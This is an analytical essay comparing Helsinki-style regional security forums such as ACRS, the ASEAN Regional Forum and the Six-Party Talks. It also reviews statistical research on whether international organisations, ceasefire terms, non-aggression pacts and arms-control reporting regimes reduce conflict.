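In their peace treaty of October 1994, Israel and Jordan committed to creating a Conference on Security and Co-operation in the Middle East, modelled on the Helsinki process. The conference has never met. Governments in Asia and around the Mediterranean have also borrowed from the Helsinki model, and the results have ranged from three decades of annual meetings to international inspectors inside a North Korean reactor complex. Comparing them helps to show how much of the European result came from holding a forum and how much from conditions in Europe.

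### The Arms Control and Regional Security talks

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union convened a Middle East peace conference in Madrid. It led to separate negotiations between Israel and each of its neighbours, and to five working groups on regional problems. One group, on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS), brought together Israel, thirteen Arab states and a Palestinian delegation between 1992 and 1995. The participants agreed to keep no official record. The fullest account is *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* (Notte and Kane, 2022). Notte and Kane interviewed 40 former delegates but could reach few from Russia, the Gulf or North Africa.

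Israel was reluctant to attend, but it depended on the United States and felt unable to refuse. It hoped for normal relations with Arab states and fewer accidental clashes, and it wanted to keep its undeclared nuclear weapons off the agenda. Egypt mainly wanted those weapons discussed. The Gulf states judged every proposal by what it would do for an Arab-Israeli settlement, and the Palestinians valued being treated like a state. The American plan was modest. In his opening speech, quoted in Landau (2017), Secretary of State James Baker suggested that states notify each other of military activities and set up crisis communication lines.

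Several of the most important governments were absent from the Middle East talks. Syria and Lebanon refused to take part until they had settled their disputes with Israel, and the organisers did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya. Jentleson (1996), who had served in the American delegation, reports in *The Middle East Arms Control and Regional Security Talks* that Syria had more than 400,000 soldiers and the largest tank fleet in the region. Syria's absence made even simple exchanges of data difficult, because Israel had to assume that anything it told other Arab states could reach Syria, which would give nothing in return.

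The first meetings were seminars on Soviet-American and European arms control. Some Arab delegates would not speak to Israelis directly, so the American and Russian chairs relayed their questions and the answers. An Egyptian delegate later told Notte and Kane that the European lessons fitted badly. He contrasted the cold war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact with the real wars in the Middle East, and wondered how states that did not recognise each other could visit each other's bases. Some Arab governments were also uneasy about the European example because the Soviet Union had taken part and then collapsed. Western admirers who credit Helsinki with bringing down communism may therefore make it harder to persuade other authoritarian governments to copy it.

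The delegates still drafted measures quickly. In November 1993 they divided their work into a "conceptual basket", for principles and long-term aims, and an "operational basket", for practical steps. By their meeting in Tunis in December 1994 they had agreed to give notice of exercises involving more than 4,000 troops or 110 tanks, according to a chronology by the Wilson Center and CNS, two American research centres. These thresholds were roughly a third of those set at Stockholm. The delegates also agreed on a regional security centre in Amman, with branches in Qatar and Tunisia, and made progress on texts about search and rescue and about preventing incidents at sea. Jentleson thought this compared well with Europe in the 1970s, and on paper it did, but the plan had no equivalent of Stockholm's compulsory inspections.

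Very little of what the delegates negotiated came into use. They held that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, so they set each finished text aside until a final settlement. The main exception was a communications network, which borrowed the CSCE's hub in The Hague. It opened on 27 March 1995 with a message from the American, Russian and Dutch foreign ministers, but carried little traffic afterwards because the participants had no working measures to exchange notices about. A rescue demonstration planned for Egyptian waters moved to Italy after Saudi Arabia objected, and only four of the regional parties came. A Canadian who worked on the rescue measures recalled that delegates would not even give a telephone number.

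The naval officers did better. One diplomat told Notte and Kane that an Israeli admiral had promised to make his captains read the draft on incidents at sea and comply with it, so that they would understand any Arab ship that used its signals. Jones (2011), who had handled the talks for the Canadian foreign ministry, also reports in *The Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group* that some states informally followed some of the texts, although nobody formally adopted any. These reports are plausible, but they come from people who had worked hard on the measures, and nobody checked what the ships did.

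### Egypt, Israel and the nuclear question

Israel wanted regional security first and arms control much later. According to Notte and Kane, it saw the division into two baskets as a way to advance regional security while stalling on arms control. Egypt accepted the division on the understanding that practical measures would not get far ahead of talks on weapons. By late 1994, when the notification measure and the security centre were nearly ready, Egyptian diplomats felt that Israel was deceiving them.

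Matters got worse because the members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which Israel had never joined, were due to decide in spring 1995 whether to extend it permanently. Washington wanted Egypt to vote for the extension, which would deprive Egypt of one of its few means of pressing Israel. At Tunis, Egypt proposed that the group declare in its statement of aims that every state in the region would join the treaty in the near future, but Israel refused.

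The Israeli foreign minister, Shimon Peres, explored a compromise, but accounts of it differ. According to press reports from February 1995, he said Israel would consider joining two years after making peace with every country in the region, including Iran. Nabil Fahmy, who led the Egyptian delegation, remembered a later offer of one year after a comprehensive Arab-Israeli peace. Fahmy advised his minister to reject it because he believed Peres had no authority to make it.

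Egypt then turned against the practical measures. At a meeting in Amman in September 1995, it inserted clauses into the security centre's draft charter that other delegates believed were meant to make the charter unacceptable. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November, and talks between Israel and its neighbours soon stalled. In the spring of 1996, the United States stopped trying to arrange formal meetings.

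The delegates still disagree about what ended the talks. The U.S. State Department's *Middle East Peace Process Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) Working Group* (2001) attributes the failure to implement the agreed measures to complications in the wider peace process. But the other four working groups, on subjects such as water and refugees, were part of the same peace process, and Jones points out that ACRS stalled before any of them. The nuclear dispute therefore explains at least why ACRS failed first, though the decline of the peace process would probably have ended it anyway.

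Egypt's motives are harder to establish. Jentleson doubted that fear of an Israeli attack could explain such a rigid position. He thought Egypt was losing its leadership of the Arab delegations, particularly to Jordan, and used the nuclear issue to bring them back into line. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Beyond the Handshake* (2001) also emphasises Egypt's concern for its regional role. Egyptian delegates reject this and say that Israel never contemplated giving up any category of weapon. Shai Feldman's *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control in the Middle East* (1997) helps to explain why Israel would not. Israel was small and outnumbered, and it regarded its nuclear capability as insurance against its enemies, some of which were absent from the talks.

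Egypt essentially objected that dialogue would substitute for a verified commitment. There is little sign that such a commitment was available in 1995, so the talks did not displace one. But Egypt was suspicious enough to block rescue procedures and exercise notices that might have been useful on their own, and it gained no nuclear limits by doing so.

### Three stages in Southeast Asia

The ASEAN Regional Forum avoided this problem by attempting less. It first met in Bangkok in July 1994. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) convened it to keep the United States engaged in the region and to get China used to consulting its neighbours. China attended partly to make sure the forum did not turn against it. The forum began with 18 participants and now has 27, including the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan and both Koreas. Taiwan, the subject of one of the region's most dangerous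 disputes, is not a participant.

A 1995 concept paper set out three stages. Governments would start with confidence-building, go on to preventive diplomacy (action to keep disputes from becoming armed conflicts) and finally develop ways to resolve conflicts. China disliked the last stage, so the ministers renamed it "elaboration of approaches to conflicts". All decisions would need consensus, and the forum would move at a pace comfortable for every participant.

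The ASEAN Regional Forum's first stage, confidence-building, produced many meetings and some voluntary disclosure. Participants have published an annual security outlook since 2000, in which each government writes its own entry, and they have held joint disaster relief exercises. The forum's concept paper also suggested a regional arms register and advance notice of major deployments for the longer term, but neither is in operation. The forum has no inspectors, and none of its measures includes anything that inspectors could check.

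The forum's second stage, preventive diplomacy, has hardly begun. Governments did not agree on a definition until 2001, and it covered only disputes between states and required the consent of everyone directly involved. A work plan followed in 2011. Thailand and Cambodia, both participants, fought over land around the Preah Vihear temple between 2008 and 2011, and Cambodia took the dispute to the UN Security Council and the International Court of Justice. In July 2025 the forum's ministers met in Kuala Lumpur less than two weeks before the two countries went to war again. The Malaysian prime minister, who was chairing ASEAN that year, brokered a ceasefire after five days, helped by President Trump's threat to halt trade talks with both countries. Fighting resumed in December.

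In *The ASEAN Regional Forum and Preventive Diplomacy: Built to Fail?* (2011), Ralf Emmers and See Seng Tan traced the problem largely to the forum's design. Consensus and respect for sovereignty made governments comfortable enough to join and exchange views. But preventive diplomacy means getting involved in someone else's dispute, and the same rules let either party keep the others out. On this view, more years of confidence-building would not move the forum to its second stage, because the first stage works only as long as no government feels pressured.

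The best evidence in the forum's favour comes from China. Johnston, whose theory of how contact changes officials is described above, studied the Chinese diplomats who dealt with the forum in its first years. They arrived suspicious of multilateral security talks. By March 1997 China was hosting a forum working meeting on confidence-building, with the Philippines as co-chair, and its officials had begun to describe security as something states could share. The forum could neither punish nor reward China, so Johnston argued that persuasion explained the change better than material incentives did.

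China's conduct at sea changed much less. Around the time of the forum's first meetings, China built structures on Mischief Reef, a South China Sea reef that the Philippines also claims. It enlarged them in late 1998, the year after the two countries co-chaired the meeting in Beijing, and later built a runway there. The officials who were persuaded belonged to a small group in the foreign ministry and did not decide what the navy built. Even if Johnston is right about those diplomats, that does not show that the forum restrained China. China may also have adopted the new vocabulary because talk of shared security gave it a way to criticise American alliances.

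Defenders of the forum can reply that it costs little and brings enemies together. In July 2008, for example, the foreign ministers of the United States and North Korea met in Singapore during the forum's annual session, along with those of China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The six governments were already negotiating elsewhere on a much more specific subject, North Korea's nuclear program.

### The Six-Party Talks and the missing samples

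The Six-Party Talks opened in Beijing in August 2003, seven months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. The United States wanted North Korea to dismantle its nuclear weapons programme. North Korea wanted fuel, relief from sanctions and assurance that the United States would not attack it. China, the host, wanted to avoid a war or a collapse on its border, and Japan wanted to know what had happened to citizens whom North Korean agents had abducted.

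In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes. The six governments at the talks called their goal "verifiable denuclearization", without saying how anyone would verify it. They agreed to proceed in steps, with each side matching the other's actions. North Korea then stayed away from the talks for over a year because the US Treasury had just taken measures against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

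The next agreements were more precise. In February 2007 North Korea promised to shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and readmit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in return for fuel oil. The reactor stopped in July. North Korea then began to disable the site, and in June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. For almost two years, inspectors could confirm that the reactor was producing no new plutonium, a kind of check that no other forum discussed in this section achieved.

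Verifying how much plutonium North Korea had already made was harder. In June 2008, the country handed over a declaration, along with thousands of pages of operating records. The United States also wanted to take samples, because a reactor's graphite core and its waste retain physical traces that scientists can use to estimate past production, and these traces are much harder to forge than records.

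In July 2008 the six governments agreed that verification would include site visits, documents and interviews with staff. American officials said in October that North Korea had also accepted sampling, and Washington removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November North Korea denied agreeing to sampling. The negotiators met in December but could not produce a written protocol. North Korea launched a rocket the following April, the UN Security Council condemned it, and North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear device in May 2009.

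The two governments share responsibility for the failure. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, acknowledged in June 2008 that Washington had moved verification from the third phase to the second, so North Korea could complain that the terms had changed. But the American demand was well founded. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a uranium enrichment plant that they said had 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea had almost certainly been working on enrichment while negotiating about plutonium, and neither the declaration nor the visits at Yongbyon had revealed it.

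The talks also had a working group, chaired by Russia, on a permanent peace and security mechanism for Northeast Asia. It drafted some principles and ended when the talks did. In 2013 the South Korean president, Park Geun-hye, proposed a Northeast Asia Peace and Cooperation Initiative that would instead begin with the environment, nuclear safety and disaster relief, in the hope that cooperation on these subjects would make security easier to discuss. Officials and scholars attended several conferences, but North Korea did not join, and the initiative lost its sponsor when South Korea's parliament impeached Park in December 2016. It never tested whether cooperation on subjects such as disaster relief can lead to cooperation on missiles.

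### Looser schemes from the Mediterranean to Central Asia

Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, proposed the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA) at the United Nations in 1992, and it held its first summit ten years later. Its members include India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and China and Russia. In 2004 they adopted a catalogue of confidence-building measures on subjects from military visits to tourism, but each state chooses which ones to carry out and with whom. Iran and Israel have therefore both been members for over twenty years without having to carry out any of the measures with each other.

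Spain and Italy proposed a Conference on Security and Co-operation in the Mediterranean in 1990. The United States was unenthusiastic, and the Gulf War and then the Madrid conference drew attention away from the idea. The European Union took up part of it in Barcelona in 1995 by launching a partnership with twelve Mediterranean neighbours, including Israel, Syria and the Palestinians. The partnership's three chapters, on security, economics and social affairs, echoed the Helsinki baskets. Its members spent five years working on a Charter for Peace and Stability, but put it aside in November 2000 after the second Palestinian uprising began. Economic cooperation continued because the EU could offer money and market access without waiting for an Arab-Israeli peace.

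Most later Middle Eastern proposals have included either Israel or Iran, but not both. The Negev Forum, which Israel and several Arab states set up with the United States in 2022, left Iran out. About 150 officials from six countries attended its working groups in Abu Dhabi, and an American official called this the largest meeting between Israel and its regional partners since Madrid, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US State Department to Revive Palestinian-Israeli Talks*. The participants repeatedly postponed the next ministerial meeting, and the forum stalled after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Iran's Hormuz Peace Endeavour of 2019 left out Israel and the United States. President Rouhani presented it days after an attack on Saudi oil plants that Washington and Riyadh blamed on Iran, and the Gulf monarchies did not take it up.

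The United Nations has held almost annual conferences since 2019 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They follow Egypt's 1995 agenda, which was aimed at Israel. Iran and the Arab states attend, but Israel does not.

In the summer of 2025, weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the former Iranian foreign minister Mohammad Javad Zarif and the diplomat Mohsen Baharvand revived the idea of a regional arrangement by proposing Menara, a network for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would renounce nuclear weapons and accept mutual verification in return for help with energy, medicine and research. Zarif no longer held office, and Israel would have had to give up its arsenal to join. Still, the proposal links a benefit to a commitment that others could check, which most other Gulf schemes have not tried to do.

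### Which European conditions mattered?

One common explanation for Europe's success is that its states had largely accepted their borders before they signed the Final Act, while governments in the Middle East and East Asia still disagreed about territory, or even about which states existed. Jordan's experience supports this explanation, since it hosted its first ACRS meeting within two weeks of signing its peace treaty with Israel. But Egypt was Israel's main opponent in the talks, even though it had made peace with Israel in 1979 and recovered the last disputed piece of the Sinai ten years later. An accepted border may make it easier for neighbours to hold talks, but it does not resolve their other demands on each other.

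It is doubtful that Europe's two clear blocs made bargaining simpler, though some observers think so. The failed troop talks in Vienna involved only the two blocs, whereas neutral countries took an active part in the CSCE. In ACRS, the practical measures advanced as the Arab bloc loosened. Without blocs, however, no country can commit another to an agreement, which is a greater problem for limits than for exercise notices.

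Parity, or a rough balance of military power, seems to matter more for limits too. Jentleson describes a dispute in the Middle East over how to define it. Arab governments compared one state with another, while Israel compared itself with all the Arab armies that might combine against it. Israel's nuclear weapons further complicated the comparison, as North Korea's weakness relative to the United States did in East Asia. Naval officers who want to avoid a collision don't need to settle such questions, which may be why the maritime drafts went smoothly.

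The cases give more support to a linked bargain, in which each side can trade something it cares about less for something it wants more, as at Helsinki. North Korea shut down a reactor in exchange for oil and diplomatic concessions. The ASEAN forum, which asks for and offers little, has neither produced a bargain nor broken down. But linkage is risky unless both sides can meet the terms. In ACRS, Israel made nuclear disarmament conditional on a regional peace that Egypt could not deliver, so a dispute over one subject stopped progress on the other.

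Outside guarantors have a mixed record. The United States chaired ACRS with Russia and did most of the organising. Israelis told Notte and Kane that Washington should have pushed Egypt harder, and Egyptians said the same about Israel. High-level American interest also faded after President Clinton took office in 1993. China could get North Korea to attend the Six-Party Talks but could not, or would not, make it accept sampling.

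On 12 July 1993 the ACRS delegates visited a better example of a guarantor, the Multinational Force and Observers, an American-backed organisation that has monitored the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty in the Sinai since 1982. The treaty limited Egypt to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the zone nearest the Suez Canal and set far tighter limits closer to Israel. The observers check the zones at least twice a month. Egypt and Israel, whose dispute wrecked the regional talks, had thus lived under verified limits for a decade. They had negotiated those limits directly, with American mediation, in exchange for land and peace, without preparatory work in a regional forum.

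Jones draws a different lesson from the Middle East. He argues that the delegates became too attached to producing texts, which gave opponents something to block, and that a new process should value regular dialogue in itself. He would also separate it from the Arab-Israeli peace process so that countries such as Iran might attend. Wider membership would correct a real fault. But the ASEAN forum and CICA have followed something close to his other advice for decades without producing the practical measures that ACRS drafted in three years.

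These comparisons cannot prove which condition was decisive. The cases are few, and Europe differed from the others in nearly every respect, including its wealth, its armies' long experience of a stable front line and the arrival of Gorbachev. The regions also influenced each other, since later diplomats knew how Helsinki had ended. ACRS might have had a different record if it had lasted longer, since it ran for less than four years and the CSCE took far longer than that to agree on inspections. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the ASEAN forum's record, because the forum has existed for more than thirty years.

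| Case | Who took part | What the main parties wanted | Agreed | Carried out | Verified | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRS, 1992–95 | Israel, 13 Arab states, Palestinians; not Syria, Lebanon, Iran, Iraq or Libya | Israel: normal relations. Egypt: an end to Israel's nuclear weapons | Draft exercise notices, naval procedures, security centres | Communications network, little used; some informal naval practice | Nothing | Stalled over the nuclear dispute as the peace process weakened |
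| ASEAN Regional Forum, since 1994 | 27 participants; not Taiwan | ASEAN: contact with China and the United States. China: no interference | Voluntary CBMs; a restrictive definition of preventive diplomacy | Meetings, self-written security reports, relief exercises | Nothing | Continues, largely in its first stage |
| Six-Party Talks, 2003–09 | Both Koreas, China, Japan, Russia, United States | United States: disarmament. North Korea: fuel, sanctions relief, security | An end to North Korea's nuclear programmes, in steps | Reactor shut down and partly disabled | The shutdown, but not past plutonium production or enrichment | North Korea left after the dispute over sampling and the rocket launch |
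| South Korean initiative, 2013–16 | Regional officials and scholars; not North Korea | South Korea: cooperation on easier subjects first | No security measures | Conferences | Nothing | Faded after President Park's impeachment |
| CICA, since 1992 | Most large Asian states, including Israel and Iran | Kazakhstan: an Asian security body. China: a larger role in one | Voluntary catalogue of CBMs | Whatever each member chooses | Nothing | Continues |
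| Barcelona process, from 1995 | EU states and 12 Mediterranean partners | EU: stability. Partners: trade and aid | Shared principles; draft security charter | Mainly economic cooperation | No military measures to verify | Charter set aside in 2000; economic work continued |

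## Statistics on forums, agreements and reporting

Political scientists try to overcome the small number of regional forums by treating each pair of states in each year as one observation, which gives them hundreds of thousands of cases. They record whether the pair had a militarised dispute, in which at least one side threatened, displayed or used force, and compare pairs that shared an organisation or treaty with pairs that did not.

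Percentages from such studies need careful reading because disputes are rare. If 0.5 per cent of pairs have a dispute in a given year, a forum that halved the risk would prevent about one dispute a year among 400 pairs. That could still matter a great deal if the dispute would have become a war.

### Which organisations go with fewer disputes

Early studies mostly counted how many organisations a pair of states both belonged to. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, pointed out that some of these studies found that organisations discouraged disputes, while others found that they encouraged them. A simple count gives a postal union the same weight as a military alliance, so Boehmer and his co-authors sorted organisations by their powers. The weakest only held meetings and gathered information, stronger ones had staff and rules for carrying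 out decisions, and the strongest could mediate, arbitrate or enforce. Only organisations with a security mandate and highly developed institutions were associated with fewer disputes. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010), in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, reported similar results.

The finding is discouraging for the ASEAN Regional Forum and CICA, which can do little except meet. The finding's main weakness is that the strongest security organisations include alliances such as NATO, and most governments join alliances with states they have already stopped regarding as enemies.

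Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, accepted that the evidence that international organisations promote peace was less robust than the evidence for democracy and trade. They proposed that the organisations that matter are those made up largely of democracies, which can make more credible commitments and settle disputes more easily. This is plausible, but democracies rarely fight each other anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the organisation adds. Their proposal also offers little help to rivals with different political systems, who are the usual candidates for a new forum.

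### How a useless forum can look effective

States that already expect peace may be more likely to join a forum. This selection bias can make forums look much more effective at keeping peace than they are.

In a hypothetical set of 200 pairs of states, half are friendly and half are hostile. Friendly pairs have a 1% chance of a dispute each year, and hostile pairs have a 10% chance. Eighty friendly pairs and 20 hostile pairs join a new forum, which has no effect on these chances.

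| | Pairs in the forum | Pairs outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 20 |
| Hostile | 20 | 80 |
| Disputes expected in a year | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Pairs of states in the forum have about a third as many disputes as pairs outside it, although the forum has no effect on disputes. A researcher who knew which pairs were friendly could compare members with equally friendly non-members and would find no difference. But researchers can't observe intentions, so they use substitutes such as trade, alliances and voting at the United Nations. If the substitute sorts three-quarters of the pairs correctly, much of the false effect remains. Among pairs that look friendly, the dispute rate is 1.7% for members and 6.1% for non-members. Among pairs that look hostile, the rates are 4.9% and 9.3%.

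Selection can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the forum does halve the risk of a dispute, but 80 hostile pairs join because they feel they need it, and only 20 friendly pairs do. Members then have 4.1 disputes a year and non-members 2.8, so the forum appears to cause conflict even though it reduces it. A raw comparison is therefore uninformative unless one knows which pairs tend to join.

The best-known test of this problem comes from monetary policy. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments accepting an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments tended to keep it. Jana von Stein (2005) argued that most of this apparent effect came from the kind of government that accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect. The three studies covered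 much the same governments and the same promise, so their results differed largely because they allowed for selection in different ways.

### What makes a ceasefire last

States that have just stopped fighting each other make a better comparison, since none of them can be called friendly. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. Ceasefires can last anywhere from days to decades, so she used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that war resumes in a given period if peace has lasted until then. She also controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder, including how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong the two sides were.

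Peace lasted longer where agreements were stronger. Fortna singled out demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for resolving disputes. A demilitarised zone limits where forces may go, and peacekeepers or observers can check it, so a monitored zone comes close to a verified commitment. Exercise notices and hotlines are not among the four measures, but they may still help, because a modest effect would be hard to detect with only 48 ceasefires.

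The joint commissions are the most interesting item for anyone who favours dialogue, because they are a kind of standing forum where officers or officials from both sides meet regularly. But they mainly deal with a specific agreement. When one side accuses the other of moving troops into a forbidden strip, the commission can check the accusation against the text and the map. A general security forum has nothing comparable to refer to.

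Monitoring alone did not always prevent war. United Nations observers watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir from 1949, but India and Pakistan went to war again in 1965. On the Golan Heights, Israel and Syria agreed in 1974 to a zone patrolled by UN troops and to limits on the forces on either side. Both governments remained hostile and still claimed the land, but they fought no full-scale war there in the next half-century. Israeli troops entered the zone in December 2024, after the Syrian government fell.

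Fortna's *Peace Time*, a book on the same subject, finds that states usually invest more in an agreement when peace is hardest to keep. If so, the raw figures would understate what strong agreements achieve, as in the second version of the example above. This is the opposite of the selection effect that one might again suspect, in which enemies accept a demilitarised zone because they have already decided to stop fighting. Fortna reached a similar conclusion about civil wars in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), where she conservatively estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed war by more than half.

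Most of her interstate ceasefires predate cheap satellite images and drones. RAND, an American research organisation, has since reviewed past ceasefires with a possible Russia-Ukraine truce in mind and considered how remote sensors could help monitor it. Sensors could make breaches easier to see but can't keep two armies apart.

### Promises not to attack

Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme (2010), in *Contracting for Peace*, found that states with non-aggression pacts were less likely to fight each other. They compared pairs of states with and without pacts over a long period, using a large collection of alliance treaties. The finding is surprising because a non-aggression pact is a promise with no inspectors and usually no limits on forces, which puts it near the bottom of the scale from talk to verified limits, with declared principles. They attributed the result to the consequences a leader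 faces at home and abroad for breaking a public promise. In the terms of the formal models, signing makes an attack less attractive, so the promise is no longer entirely cheap talk.

Other researchers doubt that the pacts themselves cause peace. Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast argue that former rivals sign partly to show other countries that their rivalry is over, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?*. If so, the peace came before the pact. Lanoszka (2025) notes in *Non-aggression pacts* that studies disagree about whether pacts affect the outbreak of violent conflict, and some find no effect.

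The text of a nonaggression pact may reveal little about its purpose. In the most famous one, signed in August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other and secretly divided Eastern Europe between them. The pact made it easier for Germany to attack Poland a week later. Germany did not invade the Soviet Union until June 1941, so in a dataset that records only fighting between the two signatories, the pact would be classed as a success for almost two years.

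A treaty's specific provisions may matter more than the promise it contains. Long, Nordstrom and Baek argued in *Allying for Peace* that allies should stay at peace longer if their treaty also provides for peaceful settlement of disputes, military cooperation and a permanent organisation. Like Fortna's joint commissions, these provisions give officials a procedure to follow when a dispute begins. However, allies are also unusually likely to want such a procedure, which may help explain any longer peace.

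### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the closest thing to a worldwide test of a verified commitment. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises two reasons to expect the treaty to work. It gives members information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and it strengthens domestic opponents of building a bomb. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

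That record is less reassuring than it sounds. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea built up its nuclear industry while it was a member and then left. Many other members had no interest in a bomb and would not have built one even without the treaty.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this last problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record on many other agreements to estimate how willing it was to join treaties in general, then adjusted for that willingness. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This method improves on comparing members with non-members. But a government's readiness to sign conventions on other subjects is only a rough guide to what it privately thinks about nuclear weapons,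 and the example of the 200 pairs shows how much bias can remain after a rough adjustment.

Statistics may never settle whether the NPT has limited proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports varied findings across thirteen quantitative studies and examines whether the treaty's effect can be identified at all. Nearly every country has joined, so few outsiders remain to compare with members, and India, Israel and Pakistan are hardly typical. The treaty may also have affected outsiders, for instance by making suppliers more careful about selling nuclear equipment. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result, if correct, favours a commitment with inspections over talk alone. It does not show how much of the effect came from the inspections, because members accept the commitment and the inspections together.

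### High compliance with easy promises

States keep most of the agreements they sign. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), took this as evidence that punishment matters less than people assume. They attributed many breaches to vague wording or a lack of money and staff, and thought discussion and practical help would usually do more good than sanctions.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that a government can easily keep a promise to do what it already intended. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deep agreements bring larger gains but also make cheating more rewarding, so they need stronger enforcement, as the formula for repeated games also implied. High compliance with little enforcement may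 therefore mean that governments have avoided the difficult subjects.

The first Soviet-American agreement on offensive nuclear missiles, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers at roughly what each side had built or was already building. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries then added thousands. Compliance with the launcher freeze was good, but it had little to do with how fast the arsenals grew.

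One answer to Downs and his colleagues is that shallow agreements can become deep. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and within three years its members had agreed to phase them out. The Helsinki measures also grew, from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections. But both cases also fit the argument Downs and his colleagues made, because enforcement grew along with the obligations. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the Stockholm Document gave states the right to inspect.

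A better answer is that depth is the wrong measure for some agreements. An army that intends no attack gives up almost nothing by announcing an exercise, but the notice may keep a neighbour from mobilising. The notice is useful because of what the neighbour learns, even if every honest army finds it easy to provide. The objection still fully applies to the claim that such notices can replace limits on weapons, because limits matter most when a government would otherwise have built more.

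Newer datasets have not resolved these questions. Brandon Kinne (2020) collected defence cooperation agreements from 1980 to 2010 and found that nearly a thousand were in force. These agreements cover matters such as joint exercises, training and exchanges of secret information, but most link partners rather than rivals. Govinda Clayton and colleagues (2023) recorded 2,202 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020, all in civil conflicts. Research on military confidence-building between hostile states must still rely heavily on case studies and counts of who files reports.

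### Who sends in the forms

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year instead, and they expanded the exchange in 1991. Each government is supposed to submit forms by 15 April on subjects such as high-security laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes.

For most of the exchange's history, fewer than half the members took part. In 2021, 92 of 183 members (just over 50%) filed returns. The annual number has since passed 100, but a large minority still files nothing. The secretariat has only a few staff, who collect and circulate the returns but have no authority to check them. Some governments let only other members read their returns.

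The Soviet Union submitted returns under the Biological Weapons Convention in the late 1980s while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, not from the returns. An honest return can still be useful, for example to explain a new laboratory before neighbours become suspicious. But the most dangerous member had the strongest reason to file a false return, and even a false return counted as participation.

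Members tried to go further by negotiating a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have allowed visits and investigations, but the United States rejected the draft. American officials said it would not catch cheats and could expose secrets about biological defence and private industry, which is close to the problem Coe and Vaynman described. The voluntary forms remained in use because members had not agreed on anything stronger, and they did not cause the protocol to fail.

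By contrast, participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms has fallen. The General Assembly created the Register in 1991, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait with weapons bought from other governments. It asks states to report each year on their imports and exports of seven types of major weapon, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. More than 120 governments reported in the peak years, around the start of the 2000s. By the late 2010s the number was usually below 60, less than a third of UN members, and participation has remained far below its peak.

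Less information was lost than a fall of that size suggests. Many reports in the years of high participation stated only that a country had traded nothing, and several of the largest exporters continued to report. If Germany lists the tanks it sold, readers can learn about the buyer's new tanks even if the buyer files nothing. When both file, each report is a partial check on the other, though nobody at the UN has the power to investigate a mismatch. The Register is weaker on weapons that a country makes for itself, because reporting those is optional, so it gives the least information about some of the countries with the largest arms industries.

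Political disputes can also quickly reduce reporting to the Register. China stopped reporting for about a decade, until 2007, because the United States listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not regard as a state.

### Thirty years of the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was created to negotiate treaties, so counting treaties is a fair way to judge it. It has 65 members, including all the nuclear-armed states, and works by consensus. It completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then spent more than two years negotiating a nuclear test ban. India blocked the test ban treaty in August 1996. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to three.

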